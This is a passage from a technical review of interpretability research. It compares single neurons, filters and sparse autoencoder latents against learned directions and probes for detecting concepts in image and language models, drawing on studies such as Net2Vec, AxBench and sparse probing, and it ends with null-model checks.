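The classification test has neither of these problems. Most categories needed up to 50 filters to reach their best accuracy, though scenes came close with about 15. This is better evidence that information about a concept is spread over many filters.

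The classification test may still underrate single filters. Fong and Vedaldi took the filter with the largest weight in the full combination, positive or negative, and trained a new classifier on it alone, rather than searching for the filter with the highest accuracy. In Haufe's two-unit example, that procedure would choose unit 2, which is useless by itself and has a large weight only because it cancels noise. The problem may be small in practice, because in the segmentation test a filter's positive weight correlated significantly with its own IoU for 82% of the concepts in conv5, so filters with large weights were often good detectors.

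Combinations did worse than single filters mostly where examples were scarce. In the conv5 classification test, they did worse on 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 training pictures containing the concept and all but one had fewer than 100. In segmentation, they did worse mainly on concepts with 10 to 100 training pictures, or on objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. This matches the noise accumulation described in the previous section.

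Fong and Vedaldi also scored each picture separately. For dogs and for trains, the best filter had an IoU of zero on many pictures that contained the object, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. For dogs and aeroplanes, they then picked pictures at every tenth of the range of non-zero scores. The combination's masks usually showed the object clearly, even near the bottom of the range, but the single filter's did so only near the top. Displaying only the pictures that activated the filter most strongly would therefore have shown its successes and left out its failures.

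### How both results can be right

Network Dissection takes a filter and looks for its best label among 1,197 concepts, while Net2Vec takes a concept and looks for its best detector. Suppose one filter has an IoU of 0.08 for dogs and a combination of 16 filters has an IoU of 0.20. Network Dissection counts the filter as a dog detector because 0.08 is above the cut-off of 0.04. This is consistent with Net2Vec's result that the combination captures dogs better.

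The segmentation test has 682 concepts and conv5 has only 256 filters, so some filters must be the best detector for more than one concept. In conv1 there are more than ten concepts for every filter, and about 15% of the filters were the best available for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and 30 in classification. Being the best filter for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the filter represents it. Concepts that share a filter sometimes have something in common. For example, filter 66 in conv5 was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a consistent pattern that the data set has no label for.

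The rotation experiment showed that filters match labelled concepts better than random directions do, which is consistent with Net2Vec's finding that learned directions usually do better than filters. Rotating a layer would reduce the number of single-unit detectors, but it wouldn't change how well Net2Vec's full classifier could do, because any weighted sum of the original averages is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. The segmentation scores could change, because that test applies a threshold to each coordinate before taking the weighted sum.

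Bau and colleagues found relatively few object detectors in networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as tracking objects in video or predicting sounds. Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of filters scored five to six times as high as single filters in networks of this kind, and two to four times as high in networks trained with labels. A network with few detectors may therefore still represent the concepts, spread over many filters.

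### A unit for monarch butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of a unit's selectivity in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. To approximate Zhou and colleagues' precision measure, they took the 60 pictures that most activated a unit and computed the largest share that came from a single class.

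Unit 1199 in fc6 has a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 pictures show monarch butterflies. It is a monarch detector under the 75% rule. But the data set contains 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits the top 60 pictures includes less than 5% of them. Gale and colleagues conclude that the precision score is misleading.

The recall is low because only 60 pictures were selected. Even a perfect detector would have a recall of 4.8% with that many. To judge the unit, we need to look at lower thresholds. Its activations on the monarch pictures range from 0 to 95, with an average of 39, and are exactly zero on 72 of them. A threshold low enough to include those 72 would also include about 600,000 other pictures on which the unit is inactive. AlexNet classified every picture in the data set correctly, so it must have recognised these 72 butterflies using other units.

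Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the share of non-monarch pictures that pass. The maximum for this unit was 0.82. They report that more than 99% of the pictures above that threshold were not monarchs, and treat this as evidence against calling the unit a detector.

But monarchs make up only 0.17% of the pictures, so even a good detector would select mostly other things. The table shows what would happen with a detector that finds 90% of the monarchs.

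| Other pictures that pass | Monarchs selected | Others selected | Share of selected pictures that are not monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,117 | 36,015 | 97% |
| 1% | 1,117 | 7,203 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,117 | 720 | 39% |

A high share of false alarms in this data set therefore mainly shows that monarchs are rare.

The figure of "over 99%" also doesn't quite fit the published counts. Because 72 monarchs have zero activation, recall at any useful threshold is at most 94%. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12% of the other pictures can pass the threshold. That is about 88,000 pictures alongside 1,169 monarchs, so at most 98.7% of the selected pictures are false alarms. The unit with the highest informedness in the study, another monarch unit, scored 0.91. At most 9% of other pictures can pass its threshold, so at most about 98% of those selected are false alarms, but Gale and colleagues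 again report more than 99%.

If we use unit 1199 only as an on-or-off detector at its best threshold, its AUROC is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. The unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, even though most of the images it flags in this collection are not monarchs.

The same study has stronger evidence against single-unit detectors. Gale and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest activation on any picture from another class, then measured the share of pictures from the unit's own class that exceeded it. The best result for any hidden unit they examined was 8%, again for monarchs. The test is strict because one unusual picture out of 720,000 can set the threshold, but allowing 5% of the selected pictures to be wrong gave a similar pattern of low recall. The study didn't test combinations of units, so it doesn't show how much better a direction would do.

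### Different statistics, different labels

Precision among the top pictures can also disagree with measures based on averages. Gale and colleagues computed a normalised mean difference for each unit,

(μ₊ − μ₋)/(μ₊ + μ₋),

where μ₊ is the average activation on a class and μ₋ the average on everything else. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a score above 0.9 for some class, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest normalised difference, 0.94, had only 11 pictures from any one class among its top 100.

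The normalisation explains much of this disagreement. Many units are inactive on most pictures, so μ₋ is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1 even if μ₊ is small. A unit that was active on only one picture would get a perfect score for that picture's class. Another unit in fc7 could get any of three labels, depending on the statistic. It scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top pictures was orangutans, which made up 14% of them.

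Network Dissection's labels also gave mixed results in this comparison. Gale and colleagues tested units that the method had labelled as bus detectors in two larger networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. One unit in VGG-16 had an average activation of 158 on buses and 15 on other pictures. Of its top 100 pictures, 53 showed buses, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. None of the other bus units did much better, and some did far worse. In the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100 pictures.

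One reason is that an IoU of 0.04 is a lenient requirement, as the earlier calculations showed. The tests also used different images, and a label that is reasonable for one collection may fail on another. Finally, Network Dissection scores positions within an image, while this test scored whole images.

Synthetic images also revealed few object detectors. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each unit and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for only 4% of the filters in conv5 and 3% of the units in fc6, compared with 59% of the output units, each of which is trained to recognise one class. The question excluded colours, shapes and textures, so a filter that detects stripes would not have counted as an object detector.

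### What lower activations show

A unit's weaker activations may belong to a different concept from its strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives an example from ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier from 2016. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and counted how many of the pictures in each range belonged to each class or group of classes. Neuron 136 in the last stage was most active on pictures of snow and skiing, but at lower levels it was active on dogs and similar animals. A label based only on its top pictures would be "snow" and would miss the dogs. The two concepts may be somewhat related, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds. Neuron 140 was more consistent. It was active on birds at all levels, though the kind of bird varied.

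To describe a neuron's whole range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng predict its activation as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled. Each concept's value is the probability that it is present in the picture, taken either from labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They fit the weights on some pictures, then use the finished description and a second SigLIP model to predict activations on others. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations. The last column shows the results when concept values come from the first SigLIP model. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 are vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches.

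| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The comparison favours the weighted sum in one respect, since the other methods give only one label per neuron and weren't designed to predict every activation. The test checks them on every activation anyway because people often read such a label as a general description of the neuron's behaviour. Even the better descriptions, with a correlation of 0.38, account for only 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations.

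*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* groups the non-zero activations of each filter in the last layer of ResNet-18 into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, it then finds a formula of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", whose labelled pixels best overlap the positions where the filter's activation falls in that range.

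The weakest activations often had no specific meaning. In 93% of filters, the lowest range received the same kind of formula as ranges in an untrained network, usually a mixture of common colours. The same was true of the second-lowest range in 37% of filters, and of the top three ranges in almost none. A high threshold therefore removes some uninformative activations, but keeping only the top 0.5% also removes many informative ones.

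The result was different in DenseNet-161, where the layer had no ReLU and activations could be negative. There, 95% of filters had no specific concept in the middle range, which contains values near zero, but only 5% lacked one in the lowest range. Strongly negative activations can therefore be as specific as strongly positive ones.

Some filters had related concepts in every range. One was active on streets at all levels, with more specific settings at higher levels. Another filter had unrelated labels, with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 filters by hand and judged about 85% to be active on unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range of activations. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas reported 31% for the strongest activations alone.

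The increase from 31% to 85% is partly due to the method, because five formulas give more chances than one to find an unrelated concept. The researchers also warn that their judgement of what counts as unrelated was subjective. In a convolutional network, weaker activations often surround a stronger one in the same picture. If a filter detects aeroplanes, the weaker activations around each plane will tend to fall on sky, even if the filter doesn't represent sky separately.

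### A bias that the top pictures hide

Pictures from the middle of the activation range can also reveal what a network wrongly associates with a concept. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network could therefore use position as a clue, although position has nothing to do with shape.

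The six pictures that most activated the output unit for "square" all showed large squares, which were not concentrated on the left. The researchers then took six random pictures for which the unit's value was close to zero, so the output favoured neither answer. Three of these showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and the remaining squares were elsewhere. The pictures near zero suggest that position affects the network's output, but the top six give no sign of this. A large square is probably easy to recognise anywhere, so position affects the ranking mainly when the shape is less clear. Six pictures are a very small sample, but the researchers knew about the bias because they had created it, and an analysis of the network's last hidden layer also showed some effect of position.

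They then used the same idea to correct biases in two sets of photographs. One task was to separate land birds from water birds, but most of the water birds in the training set had water behind them. The other was to recognise blond hair, but only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. For each class, the researchers selected pictures with output values near zero, removed likely labelling errors, and grouped the rest by their activations in the last hidden layer. They looked at the groups to see what was hard for the network to classify. In the hair task, one group contained blond people with features that the network associated with men. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, using a balanced selection from these groups.

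| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Blond or not | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

The "worst group" is the combination of class and irrelevant attribute on which the network was least accurate, such as blond men. Accuracy on these groups rose greatly, but average accuracy fell somewhat. The procedure had several steps, including human inspection, so the improvement can't be attributed to the middle range alone. The procedure also used output units, whose concepts are known in advance. A value near zero on such a unit means the network is uncertain about the class, which isn't necessarily true of a mid-range activation in a hidden layer.

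### Newer vision models

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) repeated the comparison between filters and combinations on six newer networks. Three were convolutional or mostly convolutional, and the others used transformers. YOLOv5 and DETR locate objects within a picture, while the other four networks classify whole pictures. The concepts were people, vehicles and animals in photographs of everyday scenes. On average, a single filter gave the worst segmentation, a combination of 16 filters gave a better one, and a combination of all the filters gave the best.

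The test was stricter for single filters than the original Network Dissection. Mikriukov and colleagues passed each filter's activation through a sigmoid and marked every position where the result exceeded one half, which is where the activation was positive. Many filters are weakly positive over large parts of a picture, so a high threshold set separately for each filter might have given a better mask. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of the 16-filter and full combinations, because their weights were trained for the same cut-off.

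They also found that a single direction can be too simple to represent a concept. They learned a separate direction for each picture, instead of one from all the pictures, to distinguish the object from its background, and then grouped similar directions. In YOLOv5 and DETR, the directions for "car" formed groups for nearby cars, cars at a middle distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they found only the first two groups, perhaps because their training pictures mostly show objects close up.

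Directions for different concepts also overlapped. More than 20% of the directions closest to a given one belonged to another concept. Cars, trucks and buses were often mixed together. This confusion came partly from the networks and partly from the data, in which the label "truck" covers everything from pickups to articulated lorries and some labels were wrong.

Using several directions per concept, each the average of one group, gave segmentation scores about the same as or slightly better than those of a single direction learned from all the pictures. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers scored each picture with the group direction that fitted it best. The groups were mainly useful for showing which kinds of car the network treats differently.

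Some recent methods assume that a vision model represents concepts as directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses one vector per concept and measures the concept's strength in a picture from the network's activations. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which studies models that combine images and language, assumes that a single linear projection can read any type of attribute, such as colour or material. It takes its directions from the matrix that the language model uses to choose its next word, so the row for "yellow" serves as the direction for yellow. This requires no labelled pictures, but it works only if the model represents an attribute in a picture along the same direction as the word for it. The groups of car directions suggest that one direction for a broad category of objects may work well on average but hide differences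 within the category.

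## Tests on labelled text

Researchers have repeated the comparison between single units and directions in language models, testing sparse autoencoder latents as well as neurons. Most of the tests below use Gemma-2, a family of small language models from 2024, because Google also published autoencoders for its layers.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* to compare detection and steering methods on the same concepts. It covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing descriptions of autoencoder latents. Methods that learn from labels train on 144 texts per concept. The benchmark also includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a word connected with the concept in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks.

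Methods that read activations max-pool their token scores over each text. The AUROC of these text scores, averaged over concepts, appears in Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
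| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Latent with the best training AUROC | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
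| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present. A bag-of-words classifier uses only which words a text contains. The last two methods score tokens using gradients, and they rank texts in the wrong order more often than not. Reversing the order of the input × gradient scores would raise their average AUROC to 0.754.

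The difference in means has the highest average, but the top three methods are within 0.004 of one another. ReFT-r1 is best at three sites but does much worse at the fourth. PCA and LAT, which find a concept only if it is a main source of variation in the examples, score much lower.

The bag of words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to detect most of these concepts fairly well, despite the hard negatives, and the benchmark leaves little room for good methods to differ. Its score also varies between sites, from 0.904 to 0.931. Since the bag of words ignores the activations, that variation must come from the concepts and texts, so small differences between columns aren't good evidence about which layer represents concepts best.

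### Why the latents scored badly

A latent chosen by its description scored 0.695 on average, compared with 0.942 for the difference in means. The two methods differ in both their axes and their use of labels. The difference in means used 144 labelled texts for each concept, while the latent was chosen using only an existing description.

The variant that picks the latent with the best AUROC on the training texts separates these causes, because it uses the same kind of axes. It scored 0.917, which reduces the gap from 0.247 to 0.025, so about nine-tenths of the gap came from how the latent was chosen. The 144 texts are enough to make this choice reliably, because the best of 16,000 latents unrelated to a concept would reach a training AUROC of about 0.69 by chance, well below the scores of good detectors.

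The remaining gap of 0.025 could be due to the axes, or to a direction having thousands of adjustable weights while this method only selects one latent. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) isolates the effect of the axes by applying the same selection procedure to autoencoder latents and to the raw coordinates that the autoencoder had learned to combine. For each class of text, the researchers used 600 labelled texts to choose one unit and its sign, then measured AUROC on 1,200 others. The raw coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. They came from a matrix decomposition rather than from neurons, so neurons might not do as well. But the result shows that training an autoencoder doesn't always produce a better single-unit detector than the coordinates it started from.

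### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

*AxBench* also tests steering. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the harmonic mean of the three ratings is the score. An answer that fails completely on any one of them scores zero. In the original comparison, prompting came first and finetuning, which retrains some of the model's weights, came second. Stanford NLP gives these averages over the four sites:

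| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent with the best training AUROC | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but the worst method for steering, as we might expect, since its direction is trained only to detect a concept. Choosing the latent by its AUROC greatly improved detection but not steering, so the latent that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering.

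One later leaderboard entry, a method for filtering latents, scores 0.508 on the two 9B sites, close to ReFT-r1's 0.516. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to concepts with many values, such as animals and countries, and again found no method that consistently beat prompting. The section on interventions returns to steering.

### Peaks along a fitted direction

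*AxBench* scores a text by its highest-scoring token, and the scoring method can matter as much as the choice of direction. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of turning token scores into a decision about a whole text. It used the same kind of direction throughout, the weights of a linear classifier, in a version of Llama 3.2 that handles both text and images. The table shows F1 scores on three collections of labelled text.

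| Data set | Last token | Mean over tokens | Most active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Many tokens in a passage labelled "joy" scored no higher than tokens in other passages, but a few scored much higher, and averaging dilutes those few. Detection got worse when it included activations below the top 5–10% of those on the concept's tokens. The peak activation over tokens was therefore a good statistic here, but it was measured along a direction already fitted to the concept using labels. The result doesn't imply that peak activation is a good way to choose a unit.

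### Sparse probes on neurons

A *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most *k* units. With *k* = 1 it tests the best single unit, and with larger values it shows how much other units add. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used these probes to test the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts. The paper first kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most between text with and without the concept. It then trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and trained again, going from 256 neurons down to one.

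The phrase "social security" was an example of a concept spread over a few neurons. Three neurons in one layer were more active on the phrase than on texts with only one of its two words. Each was also active on unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron would have isolated the phrase. But the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.

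One neuron in the smallest model was active on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Looking only at its top examples would have hidden this, because 16 of the top 20 from 10 billion tokens of text were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Other concepts did seem to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. Examples include French text, code in the programming language Go, and US patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

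These results depend heavily on the negative examples, the texts without the concept. If a data set for "politician" contrasts the names of politicians with random words, a probe can succeed by detecting names of people. If it contrasts politicians with other people, the probe may detect anything political. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 in a balanced test, yet titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The other tokens were section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score.

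Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some concepts may spread across more neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

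### Sparse probes on latents

If latents correspond to concepts better than neurons do, a probe that uses a few latents should be especially useful when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations on the last token of each text. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the *k* latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with a logistic probe on the original activations and with four other standard classifiers.

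To measure whether latents add anything, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, both with and without the latent probes among the options, and compared the results on new test data. With plenty of data, the latent probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. In some of those 14 tasks, another method scored higher on the test data.

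Four harder conditions gave no better results for latents:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No average gain from adding latents |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of texts with the concept | No average gain from adding latents |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | Ordinary logistic probe better on average |
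| Changed texts | Eight tasks with new languages, wording or types of name | Ordinary logistic probe usually better |

The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because under the theory of noise accumulation, choosing a few good units should help most when there are few examples. The ordinary logistic probe may have already limited the effect of noise through its penalty on large weights, whose strength was tuned on validation data. The benefit of choosing a few units also depends on the concept being concentrated in them, which may not be true for many of these tasks.

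One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of at least 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. The English examples alone would support the label "living room", but the latent covers a narrower concept. A probe that used eight latents also did badly on the French texts.

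A high AUROC can also come from an accidental difference between the two groups of texts. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation. In that data set, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts more often ended with a space. Another latent scored 0.988 or higher on four tasks because the two groups of texts in each task differed in length. An ordinary probe can learn the same kind of difference. When the researchers ran the logistic probe for ChatGPT's writing on general text, it was also most active on punctuation.

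A single latent was the better choice in one data set, which contained grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were on mislabelled sentences, such as "He will can go", which the data set counted as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe matched it more often than the logistic probe on the original activations. A likely reason is that a classifier with more weights can learn the errors in its training labels. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

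Earlier work had reported a small advantage for probes on latents, perhaps because of how it combined tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of its value on the last token, latent probes beat the last-token alternatives on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Because the alternatives still used only one token, the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to give weight to, and allowed both latent probes and the alternatives to use either one token or the whole text. The latent probes then won on only 8.7% of tasks, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text. Among eight kinds of autoencoder published between 2023 and 2024, the more recent ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

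### How accuracy grows with the number of units

Plotting accuracy against *k* shows how spread out a concept is across units. The curve rises gradually if many units each carry a little information about the concept, but starts high and stays flat if a single unit carries all of it.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 1 to 512 sparse autoencoder latents and found that AUROC rose with the number of latents on almost all tasks. The rise was fairly smooth on most tasks, but a few had a sudden jump at a particular number of latents. One latent was enough for "living room" (AUROC 0.999) and nearly enough for basketball players (0.943), while the best single latent for actors reached 0.830. So most labelled concepts still involve several latents, even though the autoencoder represents activations as a sparse combination of them.

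A score that rises as more neurons are used can have more than one explanation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of "athlete", which a model might represent with several polysemantic neurons in superposition or with one neuron for each sport. Both would give a low score for one neuron and a high score for several. Researchers can tell them apart by checking which neurons are active together. If there is one neuron per sport, each athlete should activate only one. This check doesn't work for a concept such as "living female footballer", which a model may represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. All three would be active together, as they might be in superposition, although each has a clear meaning.

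When the best single unit does poorly, its precision and recall can also help explain why. High precision with low recall suggests the unit represents something narrower than the label. High recall with low precision suggests it represents something broader, or is polysemantic. The neurons for compound words such as "social security" all had higher recall than precision. Two neurons in the largest Pythia model didn't quite match the grammatical categories in the labels. One was active on passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles, while the other was active on most verbs but not passive ones.

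### Latents that miss similar texts

In the tests so far, researchers start with a labelled concept and look for units that detect it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, instead start with a latent and test whether it activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. They call the share of new texts that activate the latent its sensitivity. This is a form of recall in which the latent's own examples define the concept.

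For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, made up of its top ten examples and five from a sample that favoured stronger activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar passages, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general or imprecise. The same problem may partly explain the poor result for description-matched latents in *AxBench*, where the descriptions also defined the concepts.

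The main test used an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. From a sample of 10,000 latents, the researchers kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still active when the surrounding text was cut short. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. An automatic test gave 1,347 latents an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

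With ten passages per latent, some of these low scores could be due to chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 70% would be active on five or fewer of ten independent passages about 15% of the time, but on two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, so the 23 lowest scores are harder to attribute to chance.

The generated passages might also have failed to match the concept. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people examples that activated a latent and asked how similar one further passage was, without telling them where it came from. People judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated. The latents therefore failed to activate on texts that people would put in the same category.

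Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders became wider, both in large autoencoders with up to a million latents and across seven designs of smaller ones. Absorption is a likely cause, since it is more common in wider autoencoders. The comparison between widths is inexact because the filters excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The remaining latents were probably simpler than average, so the figures may not apply to the excluded ones.

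### How well neurons and latents separate concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared units by how well the full distribution of their activations distinguishes concepts. For a unit and *k* concepts, let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of its activations on texts or words with concept *i*, and let *M* be the average of these distributions. The unit's score is

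*D* = √[(*H*(*M*) − (*H*(*f*₁) + … + *H*(*f*ₖ))/*k*) / log₂ *k*],

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The table gives the average over all units in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and over the latents of two autoencoders.

| Data set | Concepts | Original units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
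|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of named entity | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents separated the concepts better on every data set, and the larger autoencoder did better than the smaller one. The researchers also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept. For parts of speech, all four lists shared about 38% of their units in the original layer and 18% with the smaller autoencoder. A high average activation on nouns is therefore weak evidence that a unit is specific to nouns, even if the unit is a latent.

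Part of the latents' advantage may come from the scoring. Fereidouni and colleagues gave a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations came from one concept. Suppose a data set has two topics, and a latent is active on 5% of the sports stories and on nothing else. This rule gives the latent a score of 1. Without the rule, the formula gives 0.16 if we count only whether the latent is active, because it is inactive on nearly all the texts of both topics. A wide autoencoder has many rarely active latents, so the average scores can be high even if few latents have good recall. This would also explain how separability can rise with width while sensitivity falls.

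The original units were coordinates of the layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so MLP neurons might have scored higher. The table averages over all units, so it doesn't show whether the best latent for a concept scores higher than the best original unit. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* made that kind of comparison, though with different coordinates, and found that the latents did worse.

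Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept while leaving the others intact. They measured how much the model's accuracy and confidence fell on the target concept, minus the average fall on the others. One method reduced each activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept, given its value. This worked better on latents than on the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. A second method, which reduced each unit's activations by an amount that depended on its AUROC, worked better on latents in all 40. When the researchers set the most active units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. Latents had a consistent advantage only when the method used a measure of how well each unit, or each activation, distinguished the target from the other concepts.

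## Checks for concepts that are not there

All the methods described so far can report a concept that the network hasn't learned, or mistake one concept for another. Researchers check for this by running the same method on random directions, random labels or a network with random weights, where it should find nothing. If the results look just as good there, the original finding needs other support.

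*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the test on the language model BERT with random weights. At the usual 5% significance level, some principal components of the model's layers correlated with whether a film review was positive. One test in twenty passes at that level by chance, so a search through 4,000 irrelevant units would turn up about 200. Correcting for the number of tests should remove such findings.

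A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. That result is harder to dismiss because the activations did contain information about sentiment, even though the network hadn't learned anything about it. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and the words are often enough to tell praise from criticism.

### Random directions with coherent top images

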